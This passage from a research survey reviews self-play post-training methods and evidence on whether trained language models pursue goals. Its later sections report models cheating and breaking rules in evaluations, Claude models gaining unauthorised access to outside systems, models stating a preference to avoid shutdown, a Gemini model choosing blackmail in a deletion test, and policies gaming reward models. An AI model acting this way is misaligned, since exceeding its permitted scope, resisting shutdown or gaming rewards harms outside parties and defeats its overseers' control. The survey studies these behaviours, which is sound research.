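The method can still help because SPIN shows the model its own answers as well as good ones, while supervised training shows it only good ones. In one example, the starting model invented exact percentages for how people in Southampton commute. The dataset's answer stated that no current data was available, and after one round the model no longer gave percentages. SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, whereas two more passes of supervised training added less than one point. The first round added 2.7 points and the second 1.3, and later gains approached zero, as expected with a fixed target.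 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the target limits performance. They call it human data, but the dialogues in their dataset came from OpenAI's models.

### Winning pairwise comparisons

A preference model can set a target beyond the example answers. RLHF's reward model can too, but because it gives each answer a single score, it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), 30% of people always choose answer B over A, 35% choose A over C, and 35% choose C over B, with each group indifferent about the other pairs. B then beats A in 65% of comparisons, A beats C in 67.5%, and C beats B in 67.5%. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives A the highest score by a small margin. The policy with the highest reward therefore always answers A, even though people choose B over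 A 65% of the time.

Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model, which reads two answers and predicts how often people choose the first. They then look for the policy that solves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two answer-writers, a distribution over answers that no other distribution beats more than half the time. In the example, it gives A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. It also changes gradually as the population changes. If the first group grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, the reward-maximising policy jumps from always A to always B, while the equilibrium moves to 32%, 32% and 36%. Munos and colleagues consider the mixture a better reflection of diverse preferences. However, it does not match answers to people, because each user gets a random draw.

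Training a model against its latest copy can cycle through strategies without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors. Nash-MD avoids this by having the model play against a blend of its current self and its starting version, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting version. If the policy can set the probability of every answer separately, it provably approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, so the trainer doesn't have to store and average past versions.

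Munos and colleagues tested the approach on summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A model trained against an opponent weighted one-eighth towards the starting version beat an RLHF model in 60% of comparisons. A model trained by plain self-play won 49%. A model trained only to beat the fixed starting version won 15%, although it beat that version 94% of the time. They warn that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the two methods learned from the feedback of different models and were not tuned separately. Their evidence on the choice of opponent is stronger, because the self-play variants used the same preference model and settings.

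Unlike SPIN, this method can train the policy to give better answers than those in its data, but the preference model determines which answers count as better. If raters favour long answers regardless of content, self-play will favour them too.

### A model that sets its own tasks

Both methods so far use prompts that somebody else supplied. In proposer-solver training, the model writes the prompts too. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives one model two roles, each with its own instructions. The Challenger writes a request for a given type of task, such as answering a question, and the Solver answers each request several times. A separate reward model scores the answers.

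The Solver's baseline is the average score of its answers to the same request, as in GRPO. The Challenger's advantage for a request is the average score over all requests minus the average score for that request, so it is rewarded for writing requests that the Solver handles badly. Suppose the answers to one request score 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the answers to another score 1, 2, 4 and 5. The averages are 7 and 3, and the overall average is 5. The Solver's best answer has an advantage of 1 on the easy request and 2 on the hard one. The Challenger's advantage is −2 for the easy request and +2 for the hard one.

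If these rewards were the only training signal, the Challenger could win by writing gibberish. A KL penalty discourages that, because a meaningless string has a very low probability under the starting model. Kuba and colleagues found that some runs still degenerated into nonsense despite the penalty. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful, because the reward model scored such answers highly.

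Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score. The starting model rates each request together with its answer, giving up to seven points for qualities such as a clear task and a helpful, well-organised reply. Both players receive these points. Suppose the exchanges on the easy request in the example average 6 quality points, while the hard request is gibberish and gets none. The Challenger's reward is then −7 + 6 = −1 for the easy request and −3 + 0 = −3 for the gibberish, so it earns a higher reward by writing the sensible request. With the quality score, they could continue training more or less indefinitely.

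The quality score rewards clarity, but none of its seven criteria measures whether an answer is true. After 1,000 steps, one Challenger generated a request for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. The Solver's answer described this as highly challenging, if not impossible, but still gave a design. It put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times surface pressure, when the true ratio is about 11. Although the request was harder than the early ones, a model cannot learn to build a submarine from scores based only on text.

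Kuba and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and compared its answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark with those of the starting model. The starting model wins a third of comparisons against itself, and the rest are ties or losses. Ordinary GRPO on an existing set of prompts raised the win rate to 40.9%, and self-play with no prompt dataset raised it to 40.6%. Self-play on top of the GRPO model reached 43.1% with the quality score and 40.0% without it. The gains were largest on open-ended conversation. Performance fell on one set of typical chatbot requests, probably because the Challenger's requests were tidy and structured in style.

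### Keeping the tasks solvable

A reward that always favours harder tasks favours impossible ones most of all. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, a method for questions about long documents, changed the shape of the reward to avoid this. The model writes a question and a reference answer from a set of documents, then tries to answer the question eight times. The question earns the most when half the attempts succeed:

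| Successful attempts out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the question | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 |

A question gets no reward if it is trivial or if its reference answer is so wrong that no attempt matches it. A question that the model can answer without the documents gets a reward of −0.5. The model also judges whether an attempt matches the reference answer by voting eight times, and it gets a reward for each vote that agrees with the majority. This trains the model to judge consistently, but not necessarily correctly.

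*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) aims to train models to use a search engine without relying on hand-written questions or risking generated questions with wrong answers. It checks the generated questions against outside evidence. The proposer receives an answer, such as a doctor's name, searches Wikipedia for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it. The solver sees only the question and does its own search. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the proposer receives 1 minus the solver's success rate. If the solver answers correctly in two of five attempts, the proposer receives 0.6.

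If a question's stated answer were wrong, the proposer would get a full point, because a correct answer would be marked wrong. Before scoring a question, the trainer therefore gives the model the documents that the proposer found and has it answer without searching. If the model fails, the trainer discards the question. But a proposer that had read five biographies could still ask which person was born first, which can be answered from those five documents but not from the whole encyclopaedia. Lu and colleagues mixed in unrelated documents so that such questions would fail the check. On general-knowledge questions, the trained model scored 49.5% with no check, 58.5% with the check alone, and 60.0% with the check and four unrelated documents, the number that worked best.

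Search self-play raised the average score of an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model across seven question sets from 41.5% to 49.5%. Training only the solver gave 44.2%, and training only the proposer gave 41.7%. Against a frozen proposer, the solver's success rate in the game soon rose to about 90%, but its scores on held-out questions rose at first and then fell because it had overfit to that proposer's questions. Gains were smaller for models that had already trained on search tasks, one of which went from 53.9% to 55.7%.

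### Text games and school mathematics

When the rules of a game decide the result, nobody has to judge the text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three two-player games: noughts and crosses, a small poker game with three cards, and a negotiation over resources. One model plays both sides, with its role stated in the prompt. It writes out its reasoning before each move, and its only reward is 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game.

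One side of a game may have a better chance of winning, so the trainer keeps a separate running average of rewards for each role in each game. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win, worth 1, gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second an advantage of 1.4. The second player gets more credit because winning from the weaker side is stronger evidence of good play. Without the separate averages, the models stopped reasoning, and their explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

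Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks unrelated to the games, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
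| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on average for all five models, and it also beat training against fixed opponents. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against a player that made random moves. Training against two fixed language models helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. The model's win rate against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its opponent's habits. In self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed near 51%.

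The gains were large for base models and small for the two models that had already been through post-training. Self-play may therefore have helped the base models partly by drawing out a habit of careful step-by-step reasoning that ordinary post-training also teaches. The game results also support this explanation. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model's win rate averaged 59.5% across six games, close to the 57.6% of a model with ordinary instruction tuning and far above the base model's 18.7%.

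To explain the transfer, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures show that the model reasons in similar ways in games and mathematics, but not that playing the games improved its mathematics.

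### Rewarding reasoning that carries over

A win gives the same reward to a player who counted the possibilities and to one who applied a rule of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which is useless outside poker. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, address this weakness by having GPT-4 read the games and rate the reasoning. They keep SPIRAL's three games and change the advantage to

advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

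φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and reusable the reasoning is, while ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. A win with a game advantage of 0.6 counts as 0 if φ and ψ are both 0, and as 0.8 if both are 1.

Because φ multiplies losses as well as wins, it doesn't reward abstract reasoning directly. If the model reasons abstractly and loses, the loss counts fully against the moves that led to it, while a loss through a crude rule of thumb may not count at all. φ therefore makes the model learn mainly from games in which it reasoned abstractly. Only ψ rewards a style of reasoning regardless of the result.

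Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 36.9% over nine benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming before training, 41.9% after SPIRAL and 47.2% after Stratagem. Some of the headline gains come from benchmarks with few questions. The score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, doubled from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers to six out of 30.

The SPIRAL figure comes from Feng and colleagues' rerun of the published code, and it is much lower than the original results on some tests. For the same starting model, Liu and colleagues reported 19.7% on the 2024 AIME and 61.6% on another competition, AMC-23, while the rerun gave 10.0% and 45.0%. On seven of the eight benchmarks that both teams used, Stratagem's score is no higher than Liu and colleagues' published SPIRAL score. Differences in testing probably explain part of this, because the starting model's scores also differ between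 the two studies. Stratagem's advantage over SPIRAL is therefore less certain than its advantage over the starting model.

Five people also rated samples of the reasoning without knowing which model had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5 for abstraction, they gave the starting model 2.5, SPIRAL 3.2 and Stratagem 4.1. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to produce reasoning that GPT-4 rates highly. But the reward no longer comes from the rules alone, and rating the reasoning reintroduces a judge that the policy might learn to exploit.

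### A larger supply of games

Three hand-written games offer little variety for training, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write more. One model describes a game, and another writes code for its legal moves and winning conditions inside a fixed template. The template's code assigns the rewards and controls what each player can see, so the model that writes the game cannot corrupt either. A third model, from a different family, writes the same game from the description alone. GAMESMITH rejects the game if the two versions ever differ on who won. The process added 26 games to SPIRAL's three, with 336 variants in all.

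With so many games, a training run visits each variant only a few times, which is a problem for SPIRAL's running averages. GameSmith's estimator, CRAB, sets the baseline by combining the results of other plays of the same variant with a forecast based on similar games. If four other plays average 0.5 and the forecast is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3.

Training has two stages. The model first imitates a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which has played the games against itself and written out its reasoning. Then it plays against itself. The average scores over 13 reasoning benchmarks were:

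| Model | Before | After imitating the larger model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitation. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's own self-play accounts for 2.4 of the 19.4 points. The teacher's reasoning mattered far more than its moves, since imitating the moves without the reasoning lowered the score to 28.8.

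The wider range of games helped. With the same amount of training text, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60.6 after imitating the teacher on SPIRAL's three games and 62.5 after imitating it on the larger set. The larger set was also better for the other three models. With the number of recorded games held fixed, the average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. Training on reasoning problems unrelated to games gave Qwen3-4B-Base a score of 60.8, so game data beat a good alternative by a small margin. For Mistral-Nemo, the non-game problems did better by 5.8 points.

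### How much human input remains

Several of these papers describe their methods as free of data, annotation or supervision. This is true in that nobody has to label each new training example, which saves a lot of work, but in every case people or earlier models supplied something that shapes what the policy learns.

| Method | Source of the score | Other outside input |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Resemblance to example answers | Prompts and dialogues from OpenAI's models |
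| Nash learning | Preference model | Human comparisons, prompts |
| Language Self-Play | Reward model and quality checklist | Task descriptions and templates |
| SPELL | Match with the model's own reference answer | Documents and three task formats |
| Search Self-play | Match with a known answer | Answers from public training sets, Wikipedia |
| SPIRAL | Rules of three games | Choice of games, role prompts |
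| Stratagem | Rules, adjusted by GPT-4's ratings | A definition of good reasoning |
| GameSmith | Rules that a language model wrote | Three templates, a larger model's games |

The list also shows where each method is likely to stop improving the model. Kuba and colleagues expect the reward model's judgement to limit Language Self-Play unless a checkable reward replaces it. A game's rules do not limit how well a model can play, but the designers chose games whose skills they expected to be useful elsewhere. The rules of poker do not reward a model for being good at mathematics, so the transfer has to come from reasoning that the model already uses for both.

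That reasoning comes largely from pretraining. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, all the methods here start from a model trained on a vast amount of human text, and most start from one that has also been instruction-tuned. A network with random weights could not recognize a card or write out an expected value. The gains also depend on the starting model. In GameSmith, the same games, teacher and training procedure added 19.4 points to Qwen3-4B-Base and 5.7 to Mistral-Nemo, although the two began within three points of each other.

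## Whether training produces a goal-directed policy

RLHF and self-play reward models for results, and the models usually get better at producing them. A model can improve by choosing actions for their expected consequences, or by continuing a text in which a competent person chooses actions that way. These are hard to tell apart while the usual actions keep working, so most proposed tests change the situation and check whether the behaviour changes too.

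### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" uses a mouse in the middle of three squares as its main example. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Heading right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and heading left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the opposite way three times in four, heading left gets the cheese 70% of the time. A mouse that seeks the cheese and knows about the ice will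 then head left, while a mouse that only learned to copy others running right will still run right.

In Kenton and colleagues' test, the mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. They conclude that a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen generally fails, because it will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. The training process passes, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They compare this to a thermostat, which will not adjust if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, although designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently.

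The test is harder to interpret for a language model. A model with frozen weights can learn from its prompt that an action now has a different effect, and it passes the test in that setting if it then chooses differently. But a pure predictor might pass too, because novels and manuals often describe people changing their plans after bad news, and a predictor that continues such a text will have the character do the same. Passing is therefore stronger evidence of goal-directedness when writers seldom describe the right response, such as walking away from the cheese to reach it.

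### Effort towards an assigned goal

Failing a test is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing a model with what its own abilities would permit:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score)

Suppose towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and a model's towers average 16 cm but could average 17 cm if it fully used the measuring skill it has shown elsewhere. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible 2 cm gain over random choice. The researchers estimated the achievable score by testing each subskill separately and simulating a model that used all of them fully.

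They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from three to five blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements to know which blocks were tallest. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these were difficult to test systematically because they frequently invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, as a text predictor does when it continues a transcript.

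*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies controlled changes to an agent's environment. The agent's behaviour held up under changes that left the task equally difficult, and under goals that required an intermediate step. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected its behaviour, which is consistent with the agent partly reacting to what goals usually look like.

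### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

A bet on a lamp illustrates the proof. The agent wins 1 if the lamp is on and loses 1 if it is off. With the switch up, the lamp is on with probability p, which the agent knows and we do not. We announce that somebody will force the lamp off with probability m, and that otherwise the switch will be up. The agent should accept the bet as long as (1 − m)p is more than ½. If it accepts until m reaches ⅓ and refuses beyond that, p must be ¾. With enough interventions of this kind, an observer can recover the causal links and their strengths from the agent's choices alone.

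The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, as a diagnosis does not alter the disease. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow actions with effects, and ask for competence at many goals instead of many environments. Let the agent succeed at every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

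√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition that happens half the time, with δ at 0.1, the limit is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. The method again relies on either-or choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, and an agent that gets 100 attempts must choose between two goals, "at most k openings" and "more than k". A capable agent will switch from the second goal to the first when k reaches 70, so the value of k at the switch gives the probability that the door opens.

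The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best policy of this kind need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. Standard RLHF scores each response immediately, so the theorem gives no reason to expect RLHF to teach a model what happens to the user afterwards. Training on long tasks with tools is closer to the theorem's conditions. The proof also assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption.

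A system needs a world model to be broadly competent, but finding one does not show that the system pursues goals. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not establish that the agent uses its world model to plan. Predictors have world models too. Richens and Everitt describe a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found an internal representation of the board in the network, and when they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

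### Calibration and variety after training

Further training can change how well a pretrained model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

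A change from prediction to reward should have this effect, because a reward for correct answers, unlike log-loss, is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer. The same paper points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 more on average than admitting ignorance.

Training can also make some behaviour less consistent. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after chat training and found that rephrasing a question changed the chat model's answers more than the base model's.

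Trained models also give less varied answers. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) attributes this to reinforcement-learning updates that make the model more confident, which concentrates its probability on fewer answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of one open model, Olmo 3, from different stages of three training routes to find where the loss occurs. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

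| Route | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct-answer model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the reasoning model, almost all of the loss of variety came from imitation, probably because its examples came from only two teacher models. Lost variety is therefore poor evidence that a model has begun to pursue outcomes. The models in the last row, trained by reinforcement learning alone, may have kept their variety partly because the training changed them so little. On school mathematics, they got 49% to 61% of the answers right on a single attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for the reasoning model. Where reinforcement learning had more effect, it could narrow the answers considerably. In the direct-answer model, it removed 37% of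 the base model's diversity on the same problems.

### Opinions and stated preferences

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reviews that result and tests a small model by making it choose between continuing and stopping. It warns that a choice to continue does not demonstrate an objective or motive of self-preservation.

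*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traces models' stated opinions mostly to the examples they imitate in supervised training. The researchers asked models 550 questions on contested topics at many points during training and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each answer. Supervised training set the stances early. On immigration, training a small Llama 3 model on examples from real chats with GPT-3.5 raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Another set of examples left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Preference training on standard data then usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. It could shift a model's stance when the researchers built pairs that differed in values.

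Training can also exaggerate patterns in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models with five sequences of supervised training, DPO and GRPO, using survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They varied the share of examples that matched one group's majority answer from 0% to 100%. All five sequences, including supervised training alone, produced models that leaned further towards the majority than the examples did. The sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated least, and letting the models reason before answering brought them close to the proportions in the data.

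Some of the resulting preferences were hard to change. The researchers tried three ways of changing one Llama model's answers without retraining it. These flipped 21% to 58% of answers when the model had been neutral after both its first and last stages of training, but at most 6% when it had leaned Republican after both. Resistance to pressure is one sign people look for in a goal, but this model acquired it by learning survey answers, which have no consequences for it to pursue.

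Training also strengthens other traits already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the internal components behind agreeing with a user's stated opinion already exist in a base model, and that later training amplifies them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave personality questionnaires to base and instruction-trained models. The instruction-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less between attempts. The paper's main finding is that such self-descriptions diverge from behaviour.

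Some researchers fit a utility function to a model's choices and treat a good fit as a sign that the model has values of its own. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. The paper instead varies a quantity in the question and checks whether the model's preference moves steadily in one direction. GLM-4.5 Base passed the paper's statistical test of predictability in 99% of cases, but its preference moved strictly in one direction in only 10%. Reasoning before answering improved coherence most where an instruction-trained model was already partly coherent, which suggests that reasoning brings out existing coherence more than it creates it.

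### Breaking rules to finish a task

How a model acts when a rule blocks a result is better evidence of whether it pursues goals than the preferences it states. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that every frontier model in the institute's cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised rules but made exceptions for itself.

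A predictor that imitated a conscientious expert would seldom cheat, while a policy trained on a score has a reason to. But cheating alone does not show that the model is pursuing the score. If shortcuts earned reward during training, the policy may repeat them out of habit, regardless of what they achieve this time. An experimenter could test this by making the shortcut useless, telling the model so, and checking whether it still takes it.

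Anthropic came closer to such an experiment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the exercises had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing the task and acted recklessly.

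The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the evidence came from real systems at about 1% of its steps. When the researchers replayed the incident, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88% at one decision point. The model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way.

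The signs changed what the model said, but they changed its actions only when the evidence was unambiguous. When its context stated that the target was on the public internet, the model stopped taking that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempt to hide what the models had done. It could not trace the incidents to a single cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning runs, but it did not become more common as training went on.

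Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. A general tendency of reinforcement learning would not by itself explain such a wide gap between one company's models, so the details of each model's training probably matter considerably.

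These results, especially the search for another route, fit the pursuit of an assigned goal. Another of Anthropic's findings fits less well. When a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing in the context, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays, but when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it did so in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. A goal-directed model that accepted the limits should still accept them three turns later, but a predictor could drift, because each further step makes the transcript look more like the record of somebody who ignores limits.

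### Continuing the story

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay from July 2026, defends that second explanation. It describes language models as predictors whose outputs are claims about which world is most consistent with what they have seen. It argues that they contain no reward or utility function and that "it's just prediction all the way down".

The essay's main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who studied how Gemini 3.1 Pro behaves in artificial test scenarios. Gemini often recognized the test and behaved badly anyway, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave well because it has noticed the test. It was more willing to act unethically if it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, and it held back if it suspected a trap. In one scenario, an AI was about to be deleted and had access to blackmail material. Gemini's reasoning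 identified this as a safety test and included the line "This perfectly fits the scenario." According to the essay, if a model had a stable preference between blackmail and deletion, its choice would not depend so much on what kind of scenario it thought it was in.

According to the essay, post-training should give models firmer expectations about what they themselves will do, so it does not treat trained models as passive. It defines actions and goals in terms of those expectations. An action is a belief that becomes more likely because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the predictor thinks probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on the predictor's actions. The essay acknowledges that the definition does not yet cover long-term goals that look improbable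 at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

The Gemini results can also be explained by outcome-seeking. A model that thinks the scenario is a puzzle with nothing real at stake has little reason to avoid blackmail, while a model that seeks the evaluator's approval should avoid it if it thinks the scenario is a trap. In both cases, the model's view of the situation matters because it affects what the model expects each action to cause.

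Korbak and colleagues showed that the policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty is also the original predictor conditioned on the text being good. Both descriptions fit the same probabilities exactly, so the dispute is hard to settle from ordinary behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes post-training as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution. The two descriptions predict different behaviour when the environment involves luck, or when the model meets a situation its training did not cover.

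### The word "agent"

Reinforcement-learning researchers use the word "agent" for whatever their methods train, which can make it seem settled in advance that training produces a goal-directed policy. In their survey *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) write that reinforcement learning turns a model from "a passive imitator into an active explorer". They define one kind of agentic AI as a system whose policy is the language model's own policy, trained to maximise a task objective. By that definition, any model successfully trained this way is an agent.

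*Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, a 2023 essay, argues that the label assumes what hasn't been shown, like a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal". "Agent" was already the standard term by 1995, before deep learning, so its use isn't based on any discovery about what large networks learn. The essay recommends saying "policy" and reserving "agentic" for networks shown to plan towards an internally represented goal.

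The essay then weighs three reasons to think that reinforcement learning produces such networks. The methods work on tasks that seem to require autonomy, they can reinforce behaviour that nobody could have demonstrated, and the policy's behaviour affects its later training data. The essay rates each reason as weak evidence, but still leans towards the view that reinforcement learning leads networks to combine their pretrained abilities in pursuit of goals.

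One commenter gave a stronger reason to think reinforcement learning could produce goals. Next-token prediction corrects the network at every token, which leaves little room for a general aim that would sometimes make its predictions worse. A reward at the end of a long task doesn't specify the steps, so the network has more freedom to develop internal goals that organise them. This argument applies better to long tool-using tasks than to RLHF on single answers. Another commenter preferred to keep the word "agent" and add that many agents are collections of reactions to particular situations.

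### Observations that would separate the two readings

The two readings predict different results if an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| Change | If the model continues a story | If the model pursues an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An action gets a new effect, and the right response is one that texts seldom describe | It keeps to the usual action | It switches |
| The role or genre changes, and every consequence stays the same | Its behaviour changes | Its behaviour stays the same |
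| A neutral summary replaces its own earlier steps | It may drop the course it was on | It takes up the task again |
| A sure gain competes with a gamble that most big winners took but that pays less on average | It gambles | It takes the sure gain |
| The usual route closes | It stops or repeats itself | It finds another route, even an odd one |

The existing evidence is mixed. The essay on self-predictors cites an experiment in which rewriting a model's identity in its instructions affected harmful behaviour about as much as rewriting its goal did, and the Gemini results point in the same direction. Both results bear on the second row, but neither experiment held fixed what the model believed about the consequences. For the third row, Claude Mythos 5's willingness to admit that its actions might have real effects had fallen to almost nothing late in the incident, then jumped to about 40%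 after the system condensed the earlier transcript. This was a change in what the model said, and Anthropic's other experiments show that such statements can have little effect on its actions. The search for a simulated alternative supports the outcomes side of the last row.

The replays do not test the first row, because they changed the evidence about harm to outsiders while the action remained just as useful for the assigned task. A better test would leave the evidence about harm unchanged and state that the action could no longer help with the task.

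The evidence also lacks a comparison with pretrained models. The cheating cases and incident replays come from models that had completed post-training. Running the same scenarios on the base model, and on versions saved between stages, would show whether outcome-seeking grows with reinforcement learning or appears earlier. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the measure would have to correct for ability, as Everitt and colleagues' measure does.

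Evidence from inside the network could help where behaviour is ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a model that merely describes a goal-seeking character would need it too. Researchers could run a stricter test, based on the Othello experiment, by changing the represented goal without changing the text and checking whether the model's actions shift towards the new goal across many situations.

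## Treating the model's own actions as interventions

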